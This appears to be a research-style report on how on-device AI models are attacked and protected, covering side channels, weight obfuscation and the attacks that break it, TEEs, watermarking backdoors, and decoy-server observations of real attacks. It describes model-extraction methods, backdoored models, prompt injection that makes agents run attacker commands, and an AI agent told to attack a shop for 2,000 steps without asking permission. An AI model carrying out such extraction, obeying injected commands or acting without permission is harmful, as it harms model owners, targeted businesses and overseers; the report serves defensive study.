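Software alone can cause some faults, without tools or an open case. In a rowhammer attack, a program reads the same area of memory so often that bits in neighbouring areas change. DeepSteal uses this effect to infer a model's weights but has proved difficult to run outside the original experiment.

### How well the methods work on real apps

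Nayan and colleagues checked whether other people could repeat published attacks. If the code was available, two graduate students had up to a week to get it working. The category that includes side-channel attacks did much worse than attacks on app packages:

| Type of attack | Studies | Code available | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels and other leaks between hardware components | 14 | 3 | 2 |
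| Unpacking apps, in some cases with memory extraction | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Researchers could reproduce only two hardware attacks, DeepSteal and DeepSniffer, and neither worked on models from real apps. DeepSniffer, which infers a model's structure from its memory use, matched its published results on the original test models but couldn't process the log files from the real ones. It also needs retraining for each type of device. DeepSteal supported only four types of hardware, all outdated.

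The other twelve attacks may still work. Eleven of them had no public code to test, and the failures with real apps were compatibility problems, which a determined attacker might solve with more than a week's work. But an attacker would usually have to rebuild one of these methods from a paper and adapt it to the target, while free tools can unpack an app in minutes.

Nayan and colleagues did not examine TPUXtract or BarraCUDA. Both used commercial hardware and real model designs, so they are better evidence than attacks on small, specially built networks. But the conditions favoured the researchers, who chose when the model ran and what input it received, and could repeat the measurement as often as necessary. Horvath and colleagues note that other programs running on the graphics chip might add noise, although they expect this to matter less on small chips, which a single model can fully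 occupy.

Side-channel attacks are much more realistic for an attacker who owns the device and wants a model valuable enough to justify weeks of specialist work than for someone who finds a locked phone.

### What protection costs

A manufacturer can shield a chip with metal or add electrical noise to make its signals harder to measure, but an owner with enough time may be able to remove the shielding. Protections built into the calculation itself are harder to remove, but they usually slow the model down.

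One defense, called shuffling, randomizes the order of the multiplications. A 3 by 3 grid has nine, so the one the attacker is targeting happens at a given moment in only one run out of nine. This makes the match between prediction and signal about nine times weaker. The number of traces an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of that factor, so it rises about 81 times. On the Orin Nano, the average would go from 300,000 traces to about 24 million. An attacker who combines the signals from all nine moments would need fewer.

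Masking splits each weight into two random parts that add up to it. A weight of 7 might be 3 + 4 in one run and 12 − 5 in the next. The chip multiplies the input by each part and keeps two separate sums, so it never handles the real weight. This doubles the number of multiplications. ReLU also needs extra work, because the chip can't apply it to the two parts separately. If the parts are 5 and −8, the real value is −3 and the result should be 0, but applying ReLU to each part would give 5 and 0, which add up to 5.

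Horvath and colleagues suggest another change, for 16-bit models, that adds almost no calculation. Most layers add a constant, called a bias, at the end of each sum. If the chip starts with the bias instead, the attacker doesn't know the first sum and has to guess the bias and the first weight together. That raises the number of possibilities from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. The change doesn't work for the 8-bit models they tested, because those store the bias in a different number format.

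A developer could disrupt TPUXtract by adding meaningless operations between layers, so that the recordings no longer line up with the attacker's examples. Researchers have also begun to design protection for this chip, as in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025). But in 2024, Nayan and colleagues knew of no industry defences against side-channel attacks on models.

The overhead is hardest to accommodate on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers in sensors and household appliances, because they have slow processors and very little memory. They are also among the easiest chips to measure, because they carry out instructions one after another. In 2019, a study called *CSI NN* recovered the weights of small networks from microcontrollers.

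A survey of such systems by Huckelberry and colleagues, summarised in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, found masking, obfuscation and TLS too demanding for them. TLS is the standard encryption for internet connections and matters when a device downloads a new model. The survey found built-in hardware protections practical, including secure boot, which checks the software before it starts, and readout protection, which blocks attempts to copy the chip's memory through its debugging connection.

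These protections block the easiest ways to copy a model and add little overhead while it is running. But they don't hide the chip's radiation, and fault injection can target the checks themselves. The survey therefore also lists voltage detectors, which can register a sudden drop in the power supply, and error-correcting memory, which can repair some changed bits. Both must be built into the hardware, so a developer who has already chosen a cheaper chip without them can't add them with a software update.

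## How well do encryption, obfuscation and protected hardware keep a model secret?

Running a whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides its weights best, but can make it many times slower. Faster methods leave disguised weights where the device's owner can read them, and by September 2026 researchers had found ways to undo several of the leading disguises.

With all these defences, an authorised phone must still be able to run the model, so everything needed to calculate its answers must be usable somewhere on that phone, which the attacker may own. Calculating on encrypted data would avoid this problem, but it is often too slow for language models, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026).

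Even if a model's weights stayed perfectly secret, anyone who can use the model could record its answers and train an imitation. Designers of schemes based on trusted execution environments (TEEs) therefore try to give the phone's owner no more than the black-box access a cloud customer has. To test a scheme, researchers train one copy of the model using the disguised weights and another without them. If the first copy is much more accurate, the disguised weights still reveal useful information about the original.

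### Disguising the model file

ModelObfuscator, a tool by Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), disguises LiteRT models in five ways. It gives layers random names, hides their weights, misstates the network's structure, adds false connections and inserts layers that do nothing. It also builds a matching version of the runtime, because the ordinary one can't run the disguised file. In tests on ten models, existing tools for reading model files failed. The disguised models ran with almost no added delay but took up about 20% more storage.

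Obfuscating a model with random layer names and fake layers works only against people who study the file without running it. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that watches the model run. The runtime uses each layer's name to find the code for that layer, so an attacker can trace even a random name to the right code. The attack tool inserts monitoring code there and copies the weights as they load. To find the fake layers, it makes one layer at a time pass on its input unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, that layer is fake.

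The tool recovered 98.76% of the weights in the ten models and distinguished real layers from fake ones with 99.89% accuracy. It took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

The same paper proposes a stronger disguise, DynaMO, which never restores the original weights. If one layer multiplies its input by 2 and a later layer multiplies by 6, an input of 5 becomes 10 and then 60. DynaMO could halve the first weight and double the second, so the first layer outputs 5 and the later layer still outputs 60. An attacker who monitors the layers sees weights of 1 and 12 instead of 2 and 6.

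With DynaMO, the attack recovered only 52.52% of the weights on average, ranging from 25% to 69% depending on the model, and correctly identified 0.5% of the fake layers. Average memory use rose 28.1%, from 58.4 to 74.8 megabytes, but ModelObfuscator alone accounts for most of that increase. On a phone, the protected models took about 1% longer to run than the originals.

The fall to 52.52% probably overstates the protection against theft, because Zhou and colleagues counted a weight as recovered only if it was within 0.0001 of the original. In the example above, a thief who copied the weights 1 and 12 would be counted as recovering neither original, even though the copy would give the same answers. DynaMO does make automatic copying harder, since the thief would also have to work out what each layer does, and the tool's success at that fell from 98.39% to 57.60%.

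The researchers say the scaling is hard to detect unless the attacker knows the original weights. If the developer adapted a public model, the attacker knows them approximately.

### Tying a model to its app

Another approach, which Huang and colleagues call model authorization, is to make the model work only inside its own app. MMGuard is one example. An app could, for instance, unlock the model with a value that depends on the developer's signature. A repackaged app has a different signature, so the model would not work there.

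This check can stop someone who copies the model file into another app, but it doesn't stop tools such as DeMistify, which leave the model in the original app and make that app run it. The check also runs on a phone the attacker controls, so a skilled attacker can watch it succeed and try to copy the result.

### Putting the whole model in a TEE

If the entire model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the phone's owner never sees the unencrypted weights, even with full control of the operating system. The developer can ship the model encrypted and keep the decryption key in the TEE, as in *MirageNet* (2026).

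The main drawback of trusted execution environments (TEEs) is that they run models slowly, because most can't use a graphics chip. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX, a widely used TEE. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, took 23.3 seconds per input when it ran entirely in the TEE, and 4.3 seconds when the graphics chip did the large multiplications with unprotected weights.

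*LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports a much larger slowdown, with full TEE execution taking 112 times as long as normal. The two results have different baselines, because the 4.3-second version of GPT2-XL still did part of its work in the TEE and so was already slower than an unprotected model.

Phones generally use a different TEE, Arm's TrustZone. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running language models in TrustZone, where saving memory conflicts with starting quickly. If the weights stay in the TEE's memory, the model can start quickly, but other apps can't use that memory. If the phone removes the weights after each use, it has to load them again. At one gigabyte per second, loading and decrypting a 4-gigabyte model would delay the first word by four seconds.

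Even a model that runs entirely in a TEE may leak information through side channels, which most of these schemes leave out of their threat models.

### Sharing the work with a graphics chip

A developer can avoid most of the slowdown by splitting the work between the TEE and the graphics chip. Most of a language model's calculations are multiplications by large tables of weights. The TEE disguises these tables and sends them to the graphics chip, which does the multiplications. The TEE then corrects the results and handles the smaller steps itself. The device's owner can read everything on the graphics chip, so the model's secrecy depends on the disguise.

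The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or the TEE might as well do all the work. Many schemes therefore use very simple disguises. They multiply each column of a table by a secret number and shuffle the columns.

Neither step changes the direction of a vector, and ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, exploits this when the base model is public. Suppose a public model contains the vector (3, 4), and the developer's training changed it to (3.1, 3.9). The TEE multiplies the private vector by 7 and releases (21.7, 27.3). The attacker compares directions using the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way:

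(3 × 21.7 + 4 × 27.3) / (5 × 34.87) ≈ 0.9996.

Here 5 and 34.87 are the lengths of the two vectors. An unrelated public vector such as (4, −3) gives a cosine of only 0.03, so the attacker can tell which public vector the disguised one came from and recover the original order of the columns.

The attacker then shrinks the disguised vector to the length of the public one and gets about (3.11, 3.91), which is much closer to the private vector than to the public one. The attacker has therefore recovered most of what the developer's training added. To correct the remaining errors, the attacker briefly trains the copy on a set of the model's own answers less than 1% of the size of the original training set.

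Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, which makes matching easier because unrelated vectors are usually almost at right angles. Training also barely changes a vector's direction. Wang and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. The average distance between a private vector and its public original was 0.0006, while the next closest public vector was at 0.80.

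In tests on five schemes, ArrowMatch recovered the order of the columns with at least 99.98% accuracy. One test used BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The private model was right 91.9% of the time, and a black-box copy was right 55.3% of the time. When a scheme called TransLinkGuard disguised the weights, ArrowMatch still produced a copy that was right 91.7% of the time, so the disguise gave almost no protection.

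The simple disguises might still be enough for a model that a company trained from scratch and kept private.

### ArrowCloak, the proposed repair

Wang and colleagues also designed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the vectors' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each column.

In the example, suppose the secret vector is (10, −8). The TEE adds three times this vector to (21.7, 27.3) and releases (51.7, 3.3). The cosine similarity with the public vector (3, 4) falls from 0.9996 to 0.65, so the match is no longer obvious.

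The TEE can still correct the result cheaply. For the input (1, 1), the graphics chip calculates 51.7 + 3.3 = 55. The TEE multiplies the same input by the secret vector, which gives 10 − 8 = 2. It then subtracts three times that number and divides by 7:

(55 − 3 × 2) / 7 = 7.

This is the right answer, because 3.1 + 3.9 = 7. All the columns use the same secret vector, so the TEE needs only one such multiplication for the whole table.

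In the researchers' tests, copies made with ArrowMatch were on average only 10% more accurate than black-box copies when ArrowCloak protected the weights. With ArrowCloak, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input, about 47% longer than with unprotected weights on the graphics chip. Inside the TEE, it took 23.3 seconds.

The tests used the attack that ArrowCloak was designed to stop. To argue that ArrowCloak would also resist other attacks, Wang and colleagues linked it to "learning with errors", a mathematical problem that many modern encryption methods rely on because nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

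### How ArrowCloak failed

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues rejected that argument and broke ArrowCloak a year after its publication (*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, 2026). ArrowCloak's designers had only rewritten its equation in a form similar to learning with errors. To show that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as that problem is to solve, they would have had to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors.

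ArrowCloak's practical weakness is that it shifts every column along the same secret vector. The shifts differ in size, so the released columns vary far more in that direction than in any other. An attacker can estimate the direction with a standard calculation called singular value decomposition. In the tests on three models, the estimate was never off by more than 0.032 degrees.

The attack, ArrowRevelio, removes that direction from both the public and the disguised vectors, then matches them as ArrowMatch does. This would leave too little to compare in vectors of two numbers, but most vectors in BERT have 768, so removing one direction leaves 767 dimensions to compare.

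ArrowRevelio recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the matches in six tests. For the film review task, the copied BERT model gave the same answer as the private model 99.54% of the time. The attack took about 12 seconds and, unlike ArrowMatch, needed no answers from the private model.

A developer could use more secret vectors, but Liu and colleagues found that this becomes expensive before it becomes effective:

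| Secret vectors | Copy agrees with private model | TEE arithmetic, compared with doing all the protected multiplications there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has only two possible answers, so 48% agreement is about what guessing would give. But at that point the TEE does as much arithmetic for the corrections as it would without the graphics chip. This compares the number of operations, not measured delays, which would depend on the hardware.

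### A shared weakness in the fast schemes

In September 2026, Zhou, Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the problem extended well beyond ArrowCloak. They examined seven schemes and found that their disguises combine just four operations: shuffling the columns, scaling them, changing a small number of individual weights, and adding a mask built from a few secret vectors.

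None of the four hides the columns' directions completely. The researchers' attack, Collapse, undoes any combination of the four if the base model is public. It exploits the common precaution of changing the secret keys regularly. Each change gives the owner another disguised version of the same weights, and Collapse needs four versions to remove the mask.

To match the columns of two versions, the attacker takes a group of columns from each and counts the independent directions in the two groups combined. Suppose each group has 32 columns and each version's mask uses two secret vectors. If both groups contain the same original columns, the total is 32 + 2 + 2 = 36. Each column in the first group that has no match in the second adds one to the total. The attacker swaps columns until the total falls to 36.

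Zhou and colleagues tested five published schemes and a combination of all four operations on ten pairs of models and tasks. The table shows the average accuracy of the copies:

| Scheme | Disguise | Copy from disguised weights alone | Copy made with Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes a few weights | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a mask | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales | 40.5% | 90.5% |
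| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Scales, adds a mask and shuffles | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four operations | Combines everything above | 39.7% | 90.0% |

Attackers with the plain weights reached 91.1%, and those with only black-box access reached 62.5%. The low scores in the third column help explain why the schemes had looked safe. An attacker who uses the disguised weights directly has a worse starting point than one who uses the public model.

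The results weaken the case for LoRO, which was attractive because it made models only 1.49 times slower. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, similarly concludes that the existing schemes with security guarantees are slow and that the fast ones are insecure.

The Tsinghua group proposes a new disguise that mixes columns with other columns and rows with other rows. It reduced the average accuracy of the copies to 62.2%, about the black-box level, and was slightly faster than ArrowCloak in a test on part of BERT. But in one test the copy reached 67%, compared with 51% for black-box access. ArrowCloak had also done well against the attack it was built to stop, and Zhou and colleagues tested the new disguise only against Collapse, without adapting the attack to it. They don't claim that it is secure in general.

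### Keeping only the private part in the TEE

A developer can also split a model so that the graphics chip receives little that is secret. Some early schemes protected the weights their designers considered important and left the rest in plain form. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) studied the security of such schemes and, according to *Game of Arrows*, showed that the plain weights still revealed too much. The paper proposed TEESlice, which keeps everything related to the private data in the TEE and leaves only the other weights on the graphics chip. TensorShield also divides a model between the TEE and the graphics chip.

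TEESlice avoids the weakness that ArrowMatch exploits because it doesn't have to disguise private weights on the graphics chip. But developers can't apply it to a finished model without an additional training step to separate the private part.

For language models, an adapter already separates the developer's additions from the public base model. But adapters are spread through the whole network, so the phone has to pass data repeatedly between the TEE and the graphics chip. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AegisGuard* that this causes too much delay. Their system measures which adapters would help a thief most, protects those and leaves the others on the graphics chip. This saves time, but it exposes some private weights, and the protection depends on choosing the right adapters.

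### Google's AISeal and Apple's arrangements

Google announced AISeal, its own form of isolation for Android, on 7 October 2026. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes a protected virtual machine, which is a separate computing environment on the same phone. A small program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from Android, so the data inside should stay private even if an attacker takes over the whole operating system, as the zero-click attack on the Pixel 9 did by taking over the kernel.

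AISeal's stated purpose is to protect the user's personal data. An assistant may need an index of the user's emails, messages and appointments, and that index would be valuable to an intruder. AISeal can keep it in an encrypted database inside the virtual machine. The design would let an assistant search the database and summarise the user's day inside the virtual machine, and only the finished answer would leave it.

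When Google made the announcement, running the model inside the virtual machine was still only a plan. Ang and Jiang say it will come through "future integrations with AICore", the Android service that provides a shared language model. Until then, any data processed by a model outside the virtual machine has to leave the protected area.

Once models run inside AISeal, it might also hide their weights from the phone's owner, though that isn't its stated aim. It can't rule out prompt injection, because a stranger's email could enter the protected database with the user's other messages. Its limits on what can leave would reduce the harm.

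As far as RSAC could tell, Apple prevents other apps from accessing the weights of its built-in language model. This protects the model from an ordinary malicious app. AISeal is meant to withstand a stronger attacker who already controls the operating system.

### Watermarks as proof after a theft

A watermark can help a model's owner prove that a copy is stolen, but it doesn't prevent copying. A common method is a harmless backdoor. The owner chooses some unusual pictures and changes the model so that it gives a particular wrong answer to each. If a competitor's model gives the same wrong answers, it is probably a copy.

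Suppose there are 20 such pictures and ten possible answers. A model that guessed at random would match all 20 with a probability of (1/10)²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. Real models don't guess at random, so the owner should also check that unrelated models fail the test.

THEMIS extracts models from finished apps and can add a watermark if the owner forgot to. A developer who still has the original model can add the watermark before releasing the app.

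To check for the watermark, the owner must find the stolen copy and be able to send it pictures. A thief who only uses the model privately, for example to prepare adversarial examples, may never be discovered. If every user receives the same marked model, the watermark can show where a copy came from but not who took it. A separate mark for each customer would solve this, but that is more practical for a company with twelve business customers than for an app with a million users.

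### Why secrecy gets most of the attention

Research on defences concentrates on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* found that about half of the defence papers it reviewed addressed attacks on intellectual property, such as model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers. It found no defence papers on adversarial attacks.

These figures count papers, so they don't show which attacks do the most damage. One practical reason for the imbalance is that the developer pays for the protection and loses money if someone steals the model, while a wrong answer may mainly harm the user.

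Keeping a model secret partly protects its users, because adversarial examples are harder to make without the weights. However, Deng and colleagues still successfully attacked about a third of the models they could only query.

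## Which of these routes have been used in real attacks?

Criminals have passed face checks by feeding false video to a phone. Attackers have also exploited flaws in Android drivers and used strangers' AI servers for their own work. These attackers wanted an account, control of a phone, or free computing power, and rarely targeted the model on the device.

Evidence about an attack comes in three grades. The weakest is a laboratory result, where researchers show that the attack can work on a model or circuit board they set up themselves. It is stronger evidence when researchers attack a product that people use, because they have to get past its real defences. The strongest is a record of somebody using the attack on a target without permission.

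| Route | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|
| Recovering weights from a chip's radiation | Laboratory |
| Backdoor that appears when a model is quantised | Laboratory |
| Taking a model out of a commercial app | Researchers, on live products |
| Voice message that takes over a Pixel phone | Researchers, on a live product |
| Instructions hidden in notifications | Researchers, on a live product |
| False camera feed in a face check | Used by criminals |
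| Flaws in Android drivers | Used by attackers |
| Model files that run malicious code when loaded | Uploaded by attackers |
| Open AI servers | Used by attackers |

These grades don't measure how much damage an attack can do. The voice message attack gives complete control of a phone, yet nobody is known to have used it outside Project Zero's research. Open servers have received real visits, but in many of the recorded ones someone just typed "hi".

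### How MITRE labels its techniques

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has used a similar scale since version 5.0.0. MITRE labels a technique "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The seven techniques under Initial Access have eight more specific forms between them. In the July 2026 version, MITRE labels nine of these fifteen entries Realized, four Demonstrated and two Feasible:

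| Label | Techniques | More specific forms |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | AI Supply Chain Compromise, Valid Accounts, Evade AI Model, Exploit Public-Facing Application, Phishing | Tampering with AI software, data, models or agent tools |
| Demonstrated | Drive-by Compromise, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | Tampering with container images; phishing by chatbot |
| Feasible | None | Tampering with hardware; phishing with deepfakes |

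At least one of these labels is out of date. MITRE gives its lowest label to phishing with deepfakes (AI-generated voices, pictures or video of real people), but the same entry describes extensive campaigns and cites a reported $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup. The label should be Realized by MITRE's definition. A low label is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't using a technique.

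A high label can also mislead, because it covers every kind of AI system. One incident on a company's development computer is enough to make a technique Realized, even if nobody has tried it on a phone. For example, MITRE labels hiding malicious code in a model file Realized, but labels changing a model's structure only Demonstrated. Changing the structure includes adding a separate network that acts as a backdoor, which is how DeepPayload altered the models in Android apps.

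### False video in face checks

Fraud against face checks is the clearest case of criminals attacking an AI feature through a phone. MITRE records cases in which fraudsters fed false video into a phone's camera path, including a tax-invoice fraud in China.

An app normally has to trust the pictures it gets from the operating system. A fraudster can modify their own phone so that other software supplies a prepared video of someone else. The app then passes the video to the face-recognition model as if the camera had just recorded it.

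The fraudster doesn't need a copy of the model, because the method doesn't depend on small pixel changes that confuse a particular network. The model may even identify the face correctly and still fail, because the person isn't there. Liveness detection is meant to catch this, so the video has to look natural and may have to include a prompted movement, such as a nod.

MITRE labels each step of such a fraud Realized: collecting the victim's personal details and photos, buying consumer hardware, generating a deepfake, and using it to evade a model. Its entry on deepfakes also names ProKYC, a tool made for malicious use. A fraudster can therefore buy much of what they need and doesn't need to understand machine learning.

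This fraud gives the attacker access to an account, usually on a bank's or government's server, and not to the victim's phone. The victim may never have installed the app. Moving the face-recognition model to a server wouldn't stop the attack, because the fraudster would send the false video there. A stronger defence is to check that the pictures come from a real camera on an unmodified phone, but this is difficult because part of the check has to run on hardware the fraudster controls.

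Companies that sell face checks also publish figures on how fast these attacks are growing, but the figures can be misleading. A vendor that doubles its customers will detect about twice as many attempts even if each customer faces the same risk, and better detection also raises the count. A growth rate is more useful if the vendor also gives the number of checks and explains how it identified attacks.

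### Exploited drivers

Attackers have used driver flaws on real phones many times. Google's threat analysts counted 16 exploited Android driver flaws between 2023 and January 2026, or about five a year. That is a minimum, because it includes only the flaws whose use Google detected. The count doesn't show how many people were attacked, and any one flaw could have been used against a single person or thousands.

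Project Zero doesn't say how many of the 16 were in drivers for AI accelerators. SentinelOne's report of an exploited flaw in Samsung's NPU driver suggests that attackers sometimes target such drivers, but most phones have many other drivers they could attack, including those for graphics and video.

Attackers also exploited CVE-2024-43047, a flaw in the driver for Qualcomm's signal processor. This chip processes data such as sound and pictures, and it can also run neural networks. The attackers wanted access to the phone rather than a model, so the case does not count as an attack on on-device AI.

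The same motive makes further attacks on AI chips' drivers likely, whether or not criminals are interested in AI. Project Zero cites strong evidence that companies selling exploits can already take control of the kernel on most Android devices. A flaw like the one in the Dolby decoder would give them a way onto the phone.

The lack of known attacks using the Dolby flaw is only mildly reassuring. Project Zero points out that even well-resourced analysts struggle to judge how likely attackers are to use a particular flaw. Successful zero-click attacks may also go unreported because the device's owner may not notice them.

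### Visitors to decoy servers

Attacks on open AI servers are easier to observe because security companies can record what visitors do on decoy servers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so every visitor is at least scanning for servers.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* describes 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in eleven days, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

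A systematic search from those two addresses began on 28 December. It tried more than 73 model names, including commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the messages were harmless, such as "hi" (sent 32,716 times) or a question about the number of US states. Such messages can reveal which model is behind a server without setting off an alarm.

GreyNoise thinks the visitors were looking for badly configured proxies, servers that pass requests on to a paid AI service using the owner's account. If so, they had little interest in the small free models that most Ollama servers run. GreyNoise attributes the search to a professional attacker because both addresses had been used in attempts to exploit other software, involving more than 200 known vulnerabilities. That history is good evidence of bad intentions, but the recorded sessions show only the search for targets, not what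 happened to any server the visitors found.

A separate group tried to make the decoys connect to outside addresses. Ollama can download a model from an address that a visitor supplies, so the group supplied the address of a service that logs incoming connections and would show whether the attempt had worked. An attacker could use the same weakness to send requests from inside a company's network. The traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of it had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests a shared tool. GreyNoise concluded that these visitors were probably security researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting flaws, but included them in its headline total of "attack sessions".

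### Reselling access to other people's AI

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe what may happen after such a search. Their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 sessions on its own decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. In the three stages they identify, automated scanners find open servers, a second group of machines tests whether the models work and how well they answer, and an online marketplace sells access at 40 to 60% below the normal price. The tests came an average of two to eight hours after public scanning activity.

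The full report by Cohen and Fogel attributes the 35,000 sessions to several attackers, not just this operation. By late January, a different campaign made up 60% of the traffic. It looked for servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to files, databases and other programs. Cohen and Fogel believe it was preparing to move further into companies' networks. This is a more worrying goal than resale, because an MCP server can give a stranger far more than free answers, but they describe only the search for servers.

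The two companies' findings also overlap. One of the two addresses in GreyNoise's search, which accounted for 30,514 of its sessions, lies within a block of 256 addresses that Cohen and Fogel link to the marketplace. Both companies may have recorded the same people, or two unrelated groups may have rented servers from the same hosting company. Either way, adding the two totals would exaggerate the number of attackers.

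Other evidence supports the general account of resale. MITRE applies the label "Realized" to the use of commercial services that resell AI access, and notes that some of them depend on stolen accounts. Open servers could also provide a steady supply of access. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 Ollama hosts that averaged 87% uptime and nearly two models each.

### What later visitors did

Later decoys recorded people using the servers as well as looking for them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts in 2026. Several visitors ran their own AI work through the decoys. One group had used up its paid credits elsewhere and made an exposed server the backup for a system with five AI agents.

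In a more serious case, a visitor used a decoy server to run Strix, an AI agent that searches for security flaws, against a French online shop. The agent's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking for permission. If the server had been real, its owner would have paid for the attack, and the shop might have traced it back to them.

Many of the other attempts Zenity recorded targeted LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to several AI providers and stores the owner's keys for them. Attackers began trying to exploit one LiteLLM flaw within five days of its publication. Another campaign made almost 3,000 attempts to steal the stored keys.

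Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes similar attacks on gateways and on software for building AI agents. Some attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency. Others searched a gateway's memory for its master key, which shows they knew how that particular gateway worked.

Wiz also reports prompt injection by real attackers, who apparently told an agent to run a command that would contact a server they controlled. They didn't need to see the agent's reply, because they could tell from the contact that the command had run. Wiz did not capture the wording of these prompts, so it reconstructed it from the commands that ran on the decoys and from published examples. The commands are direct evidence of an attack, but the prompt injection is partly an inference.

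| Decoys | Period | Recorded activity | What visitors tried to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | 91,403 sessions | Find routes to paid models; make servers contact outside addresses |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions | Find access to resell; look for connected tools |
| Zenity | 2026 | Nearly 10,000 attempts | Steal keys; run code; run their own AI work |
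| Wiz | 90 days in 2026 | No total given | Mine cryptocurrency; steal keys; give commands to agents |

The totals can't show whether attacks rose or fell, since each company ran different decoys and counted attacks differently. All four companies also sell security products or services, so they benefit if readers worry. Their detailed observations are more useful than their totals.

Less of the evidence applies to people running a model at home than headlines suggest. The most damaging attacks targeted gateways that hold many company keys, and few home users have such a gateway. Activity against Ollama servers was mainly reconnaissance and attempts to get free computing power. Decoys contain no real documents, so they can't show how often strangers have used someone's assistant to read private files. Cohen and Fogel describe this risk but report no cases.

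### Why stolen models may go unnoticed

None of the decoy studies describes anyone taking a model out of an app, because decoy servers can't detect it. They record only people who connect to them, and a thief who copies a model from their own phone doesn't need to connect to anything after downloading the app. The download looks like any other customer's to the app store. An app that detects monitoring tools might warn the developer, but the thief can disconnect the phone first.

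When attackers copy a cloud provider's model by collecting its answers, the provider has a record of the queries to examine. MITRE describes large campaigns of this kind against commercial models, often run through services that mix many customers' requests together, which makes a campaign hard to spot. MITRE labels theft of AI intellectual property "Realized", but its description concerns paid online services, so the label doesn't show whether criminals or competitors take models from phones.

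The licence sharing that Sun and colleagues found is the best sign that some companies misuse on-device models. It isn't proof, because related companies might share a licence by agreement, and copying a licence file is not the same as extracting a protected model.

Model theft is most likely to be discovered if the thief puts the model in a public app, where the owner could compare the weights or test for a watermark. But identical models in two apps often have an innocent explanation, such as a shared supplier or a free public model. A thief can also disguise the copy by training it further or compiling it into program code. A company that discovers a theft may prefer not to tell its customers.

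A small number of known cases would therefore say little about the real number. Suppose each theft had a 1% chance of becoming public, independently of the others. After 100 thefts, the probability that nobody had heard of any of them would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure. Researchers could get closer by publishing apps with watermarked models and searching other apps for copies, much as security companies use decoy servers. This would still miss thieves who never release what they take.

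Tampering should be easier to discover than theft, because an altered model has to reach other people before it can harm them. Security companies can then collect copies of the app or file and compare them with the original. A backdoor might stay hidden for a long time if its trigger is rare, but the altered file would still be there to examine.
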